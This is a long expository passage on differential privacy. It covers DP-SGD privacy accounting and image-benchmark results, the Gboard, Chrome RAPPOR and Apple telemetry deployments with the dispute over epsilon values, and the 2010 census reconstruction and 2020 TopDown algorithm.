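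Researchers were already clipping gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clipped the average of the batch. That is not enough for privacy, because one very long gradient could still reverse the clipped average and change it by up to 2C, however large the batch. When the algorithm clips each example's gradient before averaging, one person can change the average by at most C/L.

Clipping distorts training because the average of the clipped gradients may point in a different direction from the true average. A larger C reduces the distortion but requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. In the example, the noise is about as large as the signal, but a batch of 600 examples would make its effect on the average 200 times smaller. Private training therefore tends to use large batches.

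As before, the attacker may know all of the data except the record under attack. Here the attacker may even control that other data and read the model's weights. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) add in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that the usual analysis also covers the release of every intermediate version of the model.

### Adding up thousands of steps

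Training repeats this step thousands of times on the same data, so the total ε depends on composition. Abadi and colleagues give an example with σ = 4, a 1% sampling rate, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, which is 100 epochs, or passes through the data.

One step at this noise level has an ε of about 1.2 for someone whose record is in the batch. An attacker doesn't know who is in the batch, and each record has only a 1% chance of being there. This lowers the ε of a step to about 0.022 for the dataset as a whole, an effect called privacy amplification by subsampling. Adding up 10,000 such steps still gives an ε of about 220, and a factor of e^220 is too large to give any meaningful guarantee.

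The sum is so large because it doesn't account for losses from different steps partly cancelling, as with the two contradictory reports about Jessie's cancer. The strong composition theorem, a general result, uses this cancellation to give an ε of 9.34. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues invented for DP-SGD, gives 1.26 for the same training run.

The moments accountant gets a tighter figure by using the exact shape of the noise. For a given output, let c be the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without one record. For each of several positive numbers λ, the accountant calculates

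α(λ) = ln E[e^(λc)],

where E is the average over the noise, and takes the largest value over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. These values simply add up from step to step. At the end, the accountant converts the total into a guarantee with

δ = min over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε).

This conversion relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive random quantity can greatly exceed its average.

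The calculation can be done roughly by hand. Apart from some smaller terms, the paper's bound on α(λ) for one step is q²λ(λ + 1)/((1 − q)σ²). With λ = 13, this is about 0.00115 per step, or 11.5 after 10,000 steps. For δ = 0.00001, the exponent 11.5 − 13ε must equal −11.5, so ε is about 1.77. Abadi and colleagues get a lower figure, 1.26, by computing the averages numerically instead of using this bound.

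The moments accountant's advantage grows with longer training. After 400 epochs, it gives an ε of 2.55, while the strong composition theorem gives 24.22. Under the moments accountant, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps only doubled it.

In 2017 Ilya Mironov turned the moments into a separate privacy definition, Rényi differential privacy, which many accountants now use. Other accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically. f-DP describes privacy by the lowest rate of missed detections that any attacker can achieve at each false-alarm rate. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) describes the best current accountants as effectively exact, although many programs shuffle the data into batches instead of sampling it as the calculation assumes.

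Better accounting changes the reported ε without changing the model or its noise. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that this can make an old training method look like a new and better one, and they ask researchers to state which accountant they used. Researchers also usually train many versions of a model to find good settings, and each run uses the private data, but the reported ε may not include the privacy loss from this search. De and colleagues acknowledge that their ε covers only the final training run.

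### Accuracy on image benchmarks

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on two standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and their model classified 90%, 95% and 97% of the test digits correctly at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships and cats. The private model classified 67%, 70% and 73% of the test photographs correctly at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. To improve its accuracy, they had first trained its early layers on CIFAR-100, a similar collection used as public data, and then kept those layers fixed.

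De and colleagues showed that large networks can work well with DP-SGD. With a 40-layer network and no outside data, they reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, up from a previous best of 71.7% at ε = 7.5. Many researchers had concluded that large networks were unsuitable because the algorithm adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the size of the network while the clipped gradients stay the same length.

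They achieved this by combining several fairly simple techniques. They used large batches and replaced batch normalisation, a common component that mixes information between images and so makes it impossible to limit the effect of any single image. They also averaged the gradients of several distorted copies of each image before clipping. The copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee because they count as a single example.

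Pre-training on public images raised accuracy much more. De and colleagues first trained networks without privacy on images they treated as public, then fine-tuned them with DP-SGD on the private ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy at ε = 1 from 56.8% to 94.7%. On the much larger ImageNet, accuracy at ε = 8 rose from 32.4% to 86.7%. The privacy guarantee covers only the images used for fine-tuning.

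The table compares results at ε = 8. The settings and the values of δ differ somewhat.

| Benchmark | Public images used | 2016 | 2022 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 97% | – | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | – | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 73% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet | No | – | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | Yes | – | 86.7% | – |

The later MNIST figure comes from a comparison in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026). The 82.5% is from Klause and colleagues, who added a technique of their own to those of De and colleagues shortly after De and colleagues published theirs. For CIFAR-10 with public images, *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reached 97.1%, compared with 98.5% for the same network without privacy. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reached 97.0% by training on artificial data generated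 privately.

ImageNet is still very hard without public images. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% accuracy after eight and a half days on eight high-end processors. They cite 39.2%, reported by Tom Sander and colleagues in 2023, as the best result. Researchers have made more progress at small ε on CIFAR-10. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) reached 72.3% at ε = 1 by first training on randomly generated images, which contain nobody's data.

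An ε of 8 is a weak formal guarantee. It lets the probability of an output change by a factor of nearly 3,000 when one record is removed. The bound allows an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate to detect almost every record that was in the training data. The accuracy figures don't measure how much a real attacker could learn at this level.

The results that use public images are also weaker evidence about private learning than they seem. Mokhtari and colleagues tested a large model trained on two billion images and captions from the internet. It classified 99.75% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on any CIFAR-10 images. Using no private data amounts to ε = 0, yet the model's accuracy is higher than every private result in the table. A high score on CIFAR-10 may therefore mostly reflect how closely the public images resemble the private ones.

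Medical images are a better test because hospitals have reason to protect them and because the images look unlike most pictures online. Mokhtari and colleagues used EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. They measured AUC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect ranking of patients. The same large model scored 50.7% without further training. A network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned at ε = 8 scored 80.8%, compared with 83.6% for the same network without privacy and 95.1% for the best non-private model they cite. The techniques that had helped on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on EyePACS and on chest X-rays.

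Some recent methods report much higher accuracy because they protect less of the data. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4 without pre-training. Its method protects the images but treats the labels as public, so these figures aren't comparable with those for DP-SGD. The method adds randomness to the network's output probabilities instead of its gradients. An image also affects the weight update through the network's inner layers, so the guarantee for the finished model holds only if the proof covers that route too.

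### A lower limit on the noise

It is unclear whether better techniques could close the gap in accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that DP-SGD needs at least a certain amount of noise to resist the worst-case attacker. They consider one epoch, in which the algorithm shuffles the data and divides it into M equal batches, so that each record appears once. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows the clipped gradient of every record except the target, whose gradient has the maximum length C.

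This attacker can subtract everything they already know from each update, which leaves M samples of pure noise if the target is absent. If the target is present, one of the samples also contains the target's gradient, which shifts it by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The attacker doesn't know which sample that is, but can check the largest. Among M samples of pure noise, the largest is typically a little below √(2 ln M), so a shift bigger than that tends to stand out.

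This reasoning leads to the theorem that at least one of two statements must be true:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

Here κ (kappa) measures how far the best possible attack is from random guessing. It ranges from 0, where the attacker can only guess, to about 0.71. With M = 390, which corresponds to CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, the limit on σ is 0.29. If σ is below this limit, κ is at least 0.31, which means the best attack's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most 56%, compared with 100% for random guessing. The limit on σ falls very slowly as the dataset grows, to about 0.17 for 5.8 billion images in batches of 256. A similar theorem, with a smaller κ, holds for the random sampling in step 1 of DP-SGD.

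Ertan and van Dijk then trained models with this minimum noise. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, accuracy after 25 epochs fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. With batches of 512, it fell from 79.5% to 61.9%. A classifier that sorts news articles by topic lost less accuracy, going from 91.4% to 82.6%. The minimum noise also gave very little formal privacy. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, they calculated an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25.

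The theorem is a sound warning against using very little noise, but the experiments make private training look worse than it has to be. Ertan and van Dijk chose most of the training settings, including the learning rate, for models without noise, and they say they weren't aiming for the highest accuracy. De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on the same images with a much stronger guarantee, using settings suited to private training. Abadi and colleagues used σ = 6 on CIFAR-10, about 20 times the minimum. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the results in the table or show how much further they could improve.

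Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker rather than to DP-SGD itself. An attacker who sees only the finished model, or who doesn't know everyone else's gradients, may learn much less. They suggest studying weaker definitions that assume a less powerful attacker, as well as changes to the algorithm.

### Why researchers adopted it

DP-SGD became the most common way to train neural networks privately even though it lowers accuracy. One reason is that a researcher can keep the same network, data and loss, and replace only the part of the program that updates the weights. It also works for any model that learns from gradients, whereas objective perturbation usually needs a convex loss.

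The main alternative for neural networks, private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), requires more changes to the training process. It divides the data into separate parts, trains a "teacher" model on each, and has the teachers vote on how to label new examples. Each person's data affects only one teacher, so adding a little noise to the vote count hides that person's influence. But the researcher has to train many models, each on a fraction of the data, and every vote uses some of the privacy budget.

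Free software then made DP-SGD easy to try. Abadi and colleagues published their code, and researchers can now use TensorFlow Privacy, Opacus (for PyTorch) or JAX-Privacy. These libraries handle steps that are easy to get wrong, such as clipping each example's gradient separately and calculating ε. They also make DP-SGD faster. Ordinary training is fast partly because processors can compute the average gradient of a batch directly, but DP-SGD needs the gradient for each example.

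Google first released JAX-Privacy in 2022 so that outsiders could reproduce its results. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0, which is designed for large models spread over many processors and includes tools for testing the privacy guarantee with attacks. Google used parts of JAX-Privacy to train VaultGemma, a differentially private language model.

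DP-SGD also suited the way machine learning researchers already worked. Once they fix ε and δ, the proof covers the worst case, and they can compete on average accuracy as they do elsewhere. A paper can report an improvement from 71.7% to 81.4% at about the same ε, and readers familiar with CIFAR-10 can see which method did better without devising attacks or following the proof.

A shared leaderboard came too late to explain this uptake. Mokhtari and colleagues write that leaderboards were not yet established practice in private learning, and they set one up. Because it is not obvious whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better or worse than 95% at ε = 2, they propose that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8. Their leaderboard also records the privacy accountant and any public data used. According to the site's *FAQ*, a mistake in a privacy proof can invalidate a result, so entries are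 marked unverified until someone else has checked them. Anyone can check a reported accuracy by measuring it again, as in ordinary machine learning, but this does not show whether the stated ε is correct.

### Gboard

Google uses private training for Gboard, its phone keyboard, which has a very large number of users. Gboard suggests the next word as people type, and what they type can be highly personal. Google trains Gboard's language models by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its own text and sends only the update to a server that combines updates from many phones. An update can still reveal something about the text, so federated learning alone doesn't provide differential privacy.

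DP-SGD doesn't fit this setting well, because its privacy accounting relies on random sampling. Phones take part only when they are idle, charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so the server can't pick them at random. Google instead uses DP-FTRL, a related algorithm whose guarantee doesn't need random sampling. It also clips each contribution and adds noise, but it correlates the noise between steps so that much of it cancels as the updates accumulate. The unit of privacy is everything a device contributes, rather than a single example as in the image experiments.

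Brendan McMahan and Abhradeep Thakurta of Google announced the first such model in 2022, for Spanish, with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In 2023 Zheng Xu and colleagues reported in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had differential privacy guarantees, and that Google would require them for all future launches of its neural language models. By February 2024 Google had deployed more than 30 of these models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at the same δ.

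These guarantees assume the central model of differential privacy, so users have to trust Google's server to add the noise and discard the individual updates. For two of the models in the 2023 paper, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

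## Telemetry at Google and Apple and the dispute over epsilon

Years before Google's private Gboard models, Google and Apple used differential privacy to collect telemetry, the reports that software sends its maker about how people use it. Google started with its Chrome browser in 2014 and Apple with phones and computers in 2016. Both used the local model, in which each device adds noise before it sends anything. This requires less trust in the company than the Gboard models do, because the threat model treats the company, its employees and anyone who breaks into its servers as possible attackers.

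### From coin flips to Chrome

Both systems build on randomised response. In the drug survey described earlier, each participant used two coin flips and gave the true answer with probability 75%, so ε was ln(75/25), or about 1.1. For any yes-or-no question, ε = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of giving the true answer. If p were 60%, ε would be about 0.4, and if p were 99%, it would be about 4.6.

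These values cover a single answer, but a browser may report the same fact every day. In *RAPPOR*, Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) consider someone who answers one question 100 times, with new coin flips each time, and says yes 75 times. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true answer is no is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. A browser could instead flip the coins once and repeat the same noisy answer forever. That protects the answer, but a long string of noisy bits is almost unique, so anyone who sees it repeatedly can use it to track the browser.

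RAPPOR, the system that Erlingsson and colleagues built for Chrome, solves this by adding noise twice. Google used it to learn which homepages people had, because malicious software often changes the homepage without permission. Each browser takes three steps:

1. Convert the homepage's address into a string of 128 bits, in which the address sets two bits to 1 and leaves the rest at 0.
2. Go through the bits once, replacing each with a fair coin flip with probability 75% and otherwise keeping it. Store the result and reuse it in every later report about that homepage.
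3. For each report, make a new string from the stored one. Where the stored bit is 1, send 1 with probability 75%. Where it is 0, send 1 with probability 50%.

Step 2 adds the permanent layer of noise. A stored bit is 1 with probability 62.5% if the true bit was 1 and 37.5% if it was 0, a ratio of 5/3. Two addresses can differ in up to four bits, so ε is 4 × ln(5/3), or about 2.04. This limit holds even for an attacker who collects reports for years and works out the stored string exactly. Step 3, the one-time layer, makes tracking harder and gives more protection against someone who intercepts a single report, for whom ε is 0.53.

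About 14 million browsers sent reports each day, and a homepage had to be on roughly 14,000 of them before Google could detect it. Fewer than one in 200 of the 8,616 addresses that Google checked were that common, but they accounted for about 85% of all homepages. They included 31 unexpected domains. Detecting rarer answers requires far more people. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that, at ε = 1.1 with one report per person, detecting an answer takes a million people if 1% of them give it and 100 million if 0.1% do.

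The permanent layer protects users only if the true value stays the same. In an extreme case, a browser that reported its user's age in days would store a new noisy string every day, and the strings together would reveal the age. Separate questions about the same fact cause a similar problem. Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3*, a 2017 analysis by a digital rights group, examined Chrome's public code and found 135 quantities that the browser could report through RAPPOR. The total ε for repeated reports of one value was 4.39 for 107 of them and 7.78 for the other 28. Each quantity had its own budget, even when two revealed the same thing. Chrome on Android, for instance, reported a site's address when it showed a certain banner and again when the user dismissed it. By composition, a user who reported just one value for each of the 135 quantities would have a total ε of almost 690.

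### Taking Apple's software apart

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect new words, emoji, search hints and deep links, which open a particular page inside an app. It did not publish ε. To find it, Tang, Korolova and colleagues decompiled the Mac software, ran it in a debugger, and changed its settings to see how the reports changed (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

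The software added noise to each record, stored the noisy record on the device and later sent some of these records to Apple. A settings file fixed the ε of each record and the number of records the device could send per day.

| Type of data | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep links | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
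| Total | | | 16 |

Deep links did not yet work on the Mac, so its actual daily total was 6. The iPhone version allowed deep links but only one new word a day, for a total of 14.

Apple's software renewed the privacy budget each day and carried over any unused part, so someone who used no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 emoji records. A privacy budget normally limits the total loss, but this one limited only how fast the loss grew. The total ε had no upper limit, and at 16 a day it could reach 480 in a month.

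Tang and colleagues praised some of the safeguards. The code did not accept an ε above 2 for any record, and changing the settings file required switching off one of the Mac's main security features. But Apple could change the settings in any update without telling users. It had doubled the daily allowance for new words between two minor versions of the Mac software, and a test version of the next iPhone operating system raised the daily total by at least 29.

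### Apple's reply

Apple disputed these findings when Wired reported them in September 2017. The company pointed out that users had to opt in, and said it added more noise to sensitive data than the researchers acknowledged. It also objected that the researchers had added up the ε values of different types of data, as if someone could combine a person's emoji data with their health data. Apple said it did not link such data or build profiles of people over time, and that it discarded IP addresses.

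Aleksandra Korolova, who had worked on both RAPPOR and the Apple study, answered that differential privacy is meant to hold even if the company behaves badly. Apple could drop its other safeguards without users knowing, and someone else might find a way to link data that Apple thought unrelated. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, compared Apple's restraints to handcuffs made of tissue paper. He gave the example of a phone that reports every day, at ε = 14, whether its owner has a one-in-a-million disease. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, one report could raise the probability that the owner has the disease from one in a million to about 50%, and a second could make it nearly certain.

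McSherry's example uses the whole daily privacy budget on one fact, which Apple's software did not do. For health data, the Mac settings allowed two records a week with an ε of 1 each. At that rate, it would take seven weeks to reach an ε of 14. The records also showed only which types of health data people used, not their diagnoses. Apple was right that the total overstates what its staff could learn about any one fact. But the ε for emoji alone would reach 30 in a month. Apple's defence also depends on users trusting the company not to link their reports, and the local model is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

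Wired compared Google's system, which had a maximum ε of 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime, favorably with Apple's. But that limit applies to repeated reports of one value, while the Apple totals cover several types of data. Access Now credited Apple for making related quantities share a privacy budget, which Google had not done. It judged that both systems protected people well in practice but fell short by the standard of differential privacy. It mainly criticized Apple for advertising the method for over a year before publishing important details.

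*Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, a commentary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, blamed the researchers instead. It argued that a strongly private setting would have made Apple's data useless, and that academics should stop calling differential privacy workable until they could offer both privacy and useful results. The Chrome homepage study is a partial counterexample, because it found the most common homepages with a total ε of about 2 for each homepage. But it used data from 14 million people, which few organisations can collect, and even Google could not detect rare homepages.

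### What Apple does now

Apple later published its settings in *Differential Privacy Overview*, which gives an ε of 4 per record for emoji, new words, search hints and several statistics from the Safari browser, and an ε of 2 for health data types. A device may send one or two records a day for each. If these limits apply to each feature separately, they add up to an ε of 38 a day. Apple may keep the data for up to 18 months. The system covers hundreds of millions of users, according to Apple's *Learning with privacy at scale*. Brogan reports in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* that researchers at Imperial College London have since shown that an attacker could infer users' preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from such data.

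In 2025 Apple extended the method to Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. One of these, Genmoji, draws an emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". To find out which descriptions are popular, Apple checks whether a certain phrase has appeared on randomly chosen devices. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that it can detect a phrase only after hundreds of people have used it.

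This does not work for whole emails, because almost every email is different. Apple has a language model write many artificial emails and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of its owner's recent emails, which never leave the device, and reports, with noise, which artificial email is closest. Apple then uses the artificial emails chosen most often to test or train its models, or creates variations on them for another round.

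Apple does not give ε in its description of these features, although it had published the value for the older ones. In September 2026 Apple also began asking for data more directly. According to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026), iOS 27 asks users to opt in to AI training on their data.

### How much a large ε allows

The Apple case illustrates a general criticism of differential privacy. Because organisations choose ε themselves, they can satisfy the definition with a value so large that it protects almost nobody. Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy made this criticism in *Fool's Gold*, before the Apple study.

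Suppose ε = 8 and δ = 0, and an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate wants to know whether Jessie's record is in a dataset. The detection rate can be at most e^8, or about 2,981, times the false-alarm rate. That is 2,981%, so this bound doesn't limit detection. The definition treats the two datasets symmetrically, so it also limits how rarely the attacker can miss Jessie's record. The attacker correctly says "absent" 99% of the time when her record is absent, so must wrongly say it at least 99%/2,981, or about 0.033%, of the time when it is present. The detection rate can therefore be as high as 99.97%.

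| ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |
| 14 | 99.9999% |

Randomised response comes very close to this limit. At ε = 8, each person gives the true answer 99.97% of the time, so the noise hides almost nothing, but an organisation could still truthfully call the survey differentially private.

Experts disagree about how large ε can acceptably be. McSherry told Wired that anything much bigger than 1 is not very reassuring, while Kulynych writes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* that machine learning researchers generally accept values below 10. One way to choose ε is to limit how well an attack can succeed. An agency that wants to keep an attack's detection rate below 5% at a false-alarm rate of 1% needs an ε of at most ln 5, or about 1.6. The agency must still decide which rates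 are acceptable, and that depends on how much harm a disclosure would do.

### Registers, guidelines and Gaussian DP

One proposed remedy is public disclosure. For *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had deployed differential privacy and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They called for an Epsilon Registry, a public record of deployments and the choices behind them. Such a registry would have saved six months of work for the researchers who reverse-engineered Apple's software. It would also let organisations see what others had chosen for similar data, though it could not by itself stop them all from choosing large values.

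In the United States, NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226, finalized in 2025) do not set a required ε. They present a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top and supporting layers below, such as correct algorithms, secure servers and the way the data were collected. A small ε means little if a lower layer fails. Apple's first system shows why the unit matters, because its ε was 1 or 2 for each record but had no limit for each person.

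Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, a position paper accepted for the 2026 SaTML conference, want researchers to report a different number. An algorithm satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, with a smaller δ for each larger ε, and publishing a single pair discards what the others show. Gaussian DP replaces the pair with one number, μ. Imagine two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are μ apart. If an algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP, detecting a person's record is at least as hard as telling which of the two curves a single random number came from. For a false-alarm rate α, the lowest possible miss rate is

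Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number from the standard bell curve is below x.

The difference can be large. For one image classifier that De and colleagues trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8, the single pair allows a detection rate of up to 99.95% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the full analysis lowers this limit to 61%. Kulynych gives μ = 1.57 for a DP-SGD example with the same ε. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best attack then detects only about 22% of records, whereas the limit from the table above is 99.97%.

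A single value of μ also makes comparisons more reliable. Gomez and colleagues show that an algorithm using Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, since their μ values are 1.26 and 1.31. Readers who compared only ε would rank them in the wrong order. The measure also closely fits the algorithm behind the 2020 US census.

Gaussian DP would have done less to settle the argument about Apple, because it describes randomised response poorly. Gomez and colleagues give a formula for converting pure differential privacy to Gaussian DP. Under it, an ε of 8 becomes a μ of about 6.8, more than four times the μ for DP-SGD at the same ε. The same ε can therefore guarantee almost no privacy in a survey but offer real protection for a neural network.

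Cyffers argues that the difficulty of setting ε is not a serious objection to differential privacy. Privacy risk is hard to judge by any method. It is also hard to say what accuracy a classifier needs, yet researchers still report accuracy. Organisations that give up on differential privacy because nobody can agree on ε often choose methods with no guarantee. Cyffers would put the burden of proof on those who use such methods.

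On this view, the order of magnitude of ε matters, but its exact value matters less than what it covers. Cyffers uses Apple as an example of "privacy-washing", which means promoting a privacy method that gives little real protection. Cyffers writes that Apple advertised an ε of 1, but the study of Apple's software found no published value. Despite this mistake, the main point holds that a small ε per record hid a large ε per person.

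Researchers can also report a smaller ε by assuming that more parties can be trusted. Suppose 10,000 phones each add noise to a model update at a local ε of 8. If the analysis assumes a trusted server and considers only the combined result, ε falls to about 0.08, because it shrinks by roughly the square root of the number of phones. The phones add the same noise and send the same messages under either analysis. Cyffers warns that pressure to report small values encourages such choices, and that some large values are less alarming than they look. For example, a device that reports the true emoji out of 3,790 options 75% of the time has an ε of about 9.3, compared with 1.1 for a yes-or-no question with the same chance of a true answer.

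The emoji example is less reassuring than Cyffers suggests. Seeing a yes-or-no answer raises an attacker's certainty from 50% to 75%, while seeing the emoji raises it from one chance in 3,790 to 75%. The larger ε correctly reflects how much more the attacker learns from the emoji.

Cyffers also disagrees with the proposal to report Gaussian DP. Cyffers argues that researchers should calculate with tighter measures but convert the result to ε and δ so that everyone can compare it, since a slightly loose conversion does little harm. But the conversion is very loose for DP-SGD, where it raises the limit on detection from 22% to 99.97%. Reporting Gaussian DP alongside ε and δ would allow comparison with older work and show how well the best attack could do.

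## The 2020 US census and the 2026 ban on noise

Unlike Google and Apple, which chose to protect their telemetry, the US Census Bureau has a legal duty to protect its data. Title 13 of the US Code makes it a crime for Bureau staff to publish anything that lets readers identify the answers of a person or business. The law doesn't specify a method or an acceptable level of risk. The Bureau also has to publish detailed figures, because states use the population of each census block, the smallest area on its maps, to draw electoral districts with equal numbers of people.

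### Swapping and OnTheMap

For the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping. Before making its tables, it identified households likely to stand out, such as the only Asian family on a block, and exchanged their records with those of similar households elsewhere. In 2010 it left the numbers of people and adults in each block exact. It kept the share of swapped households secret, so users could not work out how much error swapping had caused.

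The Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for OnTheMap, a website that shows where an area's workers live. *Privacy: Theory Meets Practice on the Map* (2008), by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, explains the method. For each block with workplaces, the Bureau counts how many of its workers live in each block, adds some fictitious workers to the counts, and draws artificial home addresses from the result. The guarantee was a slightly relaxed form of differential privacy with ε = 8.6 and δ = 0.00001. OnTheMap attracted little controversy, and commuting data, unlike census counts, is not used to allocate political power.

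### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people it counted in 2010. The reconstruction theorem of 2003 implied that so many accurate statistics might reveal the underlying records. A team under John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, tested this using about 6.2 billion of the published statistics.

The team wrote a set of equations for each block. The unknowns were the number of residents with each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, and each published figure, such as three men aged 22 to 24, gave one equation. Software searched for whole numbers that satisfied all the equations. This produced a record of each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, but not their name. When the team compared these records with the confidential ones, 46% matched exactly, and 71% matched if ages could be off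 by a year.

To attach names, the team searched commercial databases for people with the same block, sex and age. It found a candidate for 138 million records, or 45% of the population. It confirmed 52 million of these (17% of the population and 38% of the candidates) against the confidential data. In a 2021 court declaration, Abowd added a scenario in which the attacker's list of names is about as good as the Bureau's own. Confirmed re-identifications then rise to 179 million, or 58% of the population.

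Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had no control group to show how often guesses would match real people by chance. If a block has 100 residents, each equally likely to be any of 75 ages and either sex, a random guess at age and sex matches at least one of them about 49% of the time. Using actual block sizes, Ruggles and Van Riper calculated a national figure of 52.6%. They then assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block, which is right for 77.8% of people. Together, these guesses match someone on age, sex, race and ethnicity 40.9% of the time, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

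Abowd and colleagues replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). This time they used 34 published tables and grouped ages into the 38 bands that the Bureau reports for blocks. They showed that in 70% of blocks, which held 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every record was correct. Within these blocks, they then looked for people who were easy to single out and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common on the block. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for these people, but the reconstruction was 95% accurate for 3.4 million of them.

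Ruggles and Van Riper's control group shows that the 46% match rate is poor evidence of a threat, but it does not explain the later result. On a block with 95 white residents and five others, guessing "white" for everyone is 95% accurate but reveals nothing about the other five, and the reconstruction matters because of what it reveals about them. The 3.4 million people are only about 1% of the population, so whether the 2010 protections failed depends partly on whether they are judged by how well they protected the average resident or the most exposed residents. Title 13 refers to any particular individual, which favours judging by the most exposed. Critics can still reasonably ask how much harm an attacker could do by learning someone's race and ethnicity after already finding their name, address, age and sex elsewhere.

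### The TopDown algorithm

The Bureau decided that more swapping would not solve the problem and built a differentially private system, the TopDown algorithm, for the 2020 census. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe it in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*. For the redistricting data, which states use to draw districts, it works as follows:

1. Sort residents into 2,016 types, which combine 63 racial categories, Hispanic or not, adult or child, and eight kinds of living arrangement, such as a household, a prison or a college dormitory.
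2. Count the types in the nation and in every state, county, tract, group of blocks and block. Add separate random noise to each count, from a whole-number version of the bell curve.
3. For the nation, find non-negative whole numbers that fit the noisy counts as closely as possible.
4. Do the same for the states, with the extra condition that their figures add up to the national ones from step 3.
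5. Continue down to the blocks, making each level add up to the one above.

Steps 3 to 5 post-process the noisy counts, which does not raise ε. But they also use a few figures that the Bureau kept exact: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of dormitories, prisons and similar facilities of each kind in each block. The guarantee does not cover what these figures reveal. Unlike in 2010, the number of people in each block was not kept exact.

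The Bureau had to divide the privacy budget among the levels. It measured the budget in ρ (rho), which suits bell-curve noise and adds up across computations as ε does. The total for data about people was 2.56. The last column shows the standard deviation of the noise if a level used its whole share on a single count, which is 1/√ρ, where ρ is that level's share.

| Level | Share of budget | Noise if spent on one count |
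|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 3.9 |
| States | 35.1% | 1.1 |
| Counties | 10.9% | 1.9 |
| Tracts | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Groups of blocks | 30.6% | 1.1 |
| Blocks | 4.0% | 3.1 |

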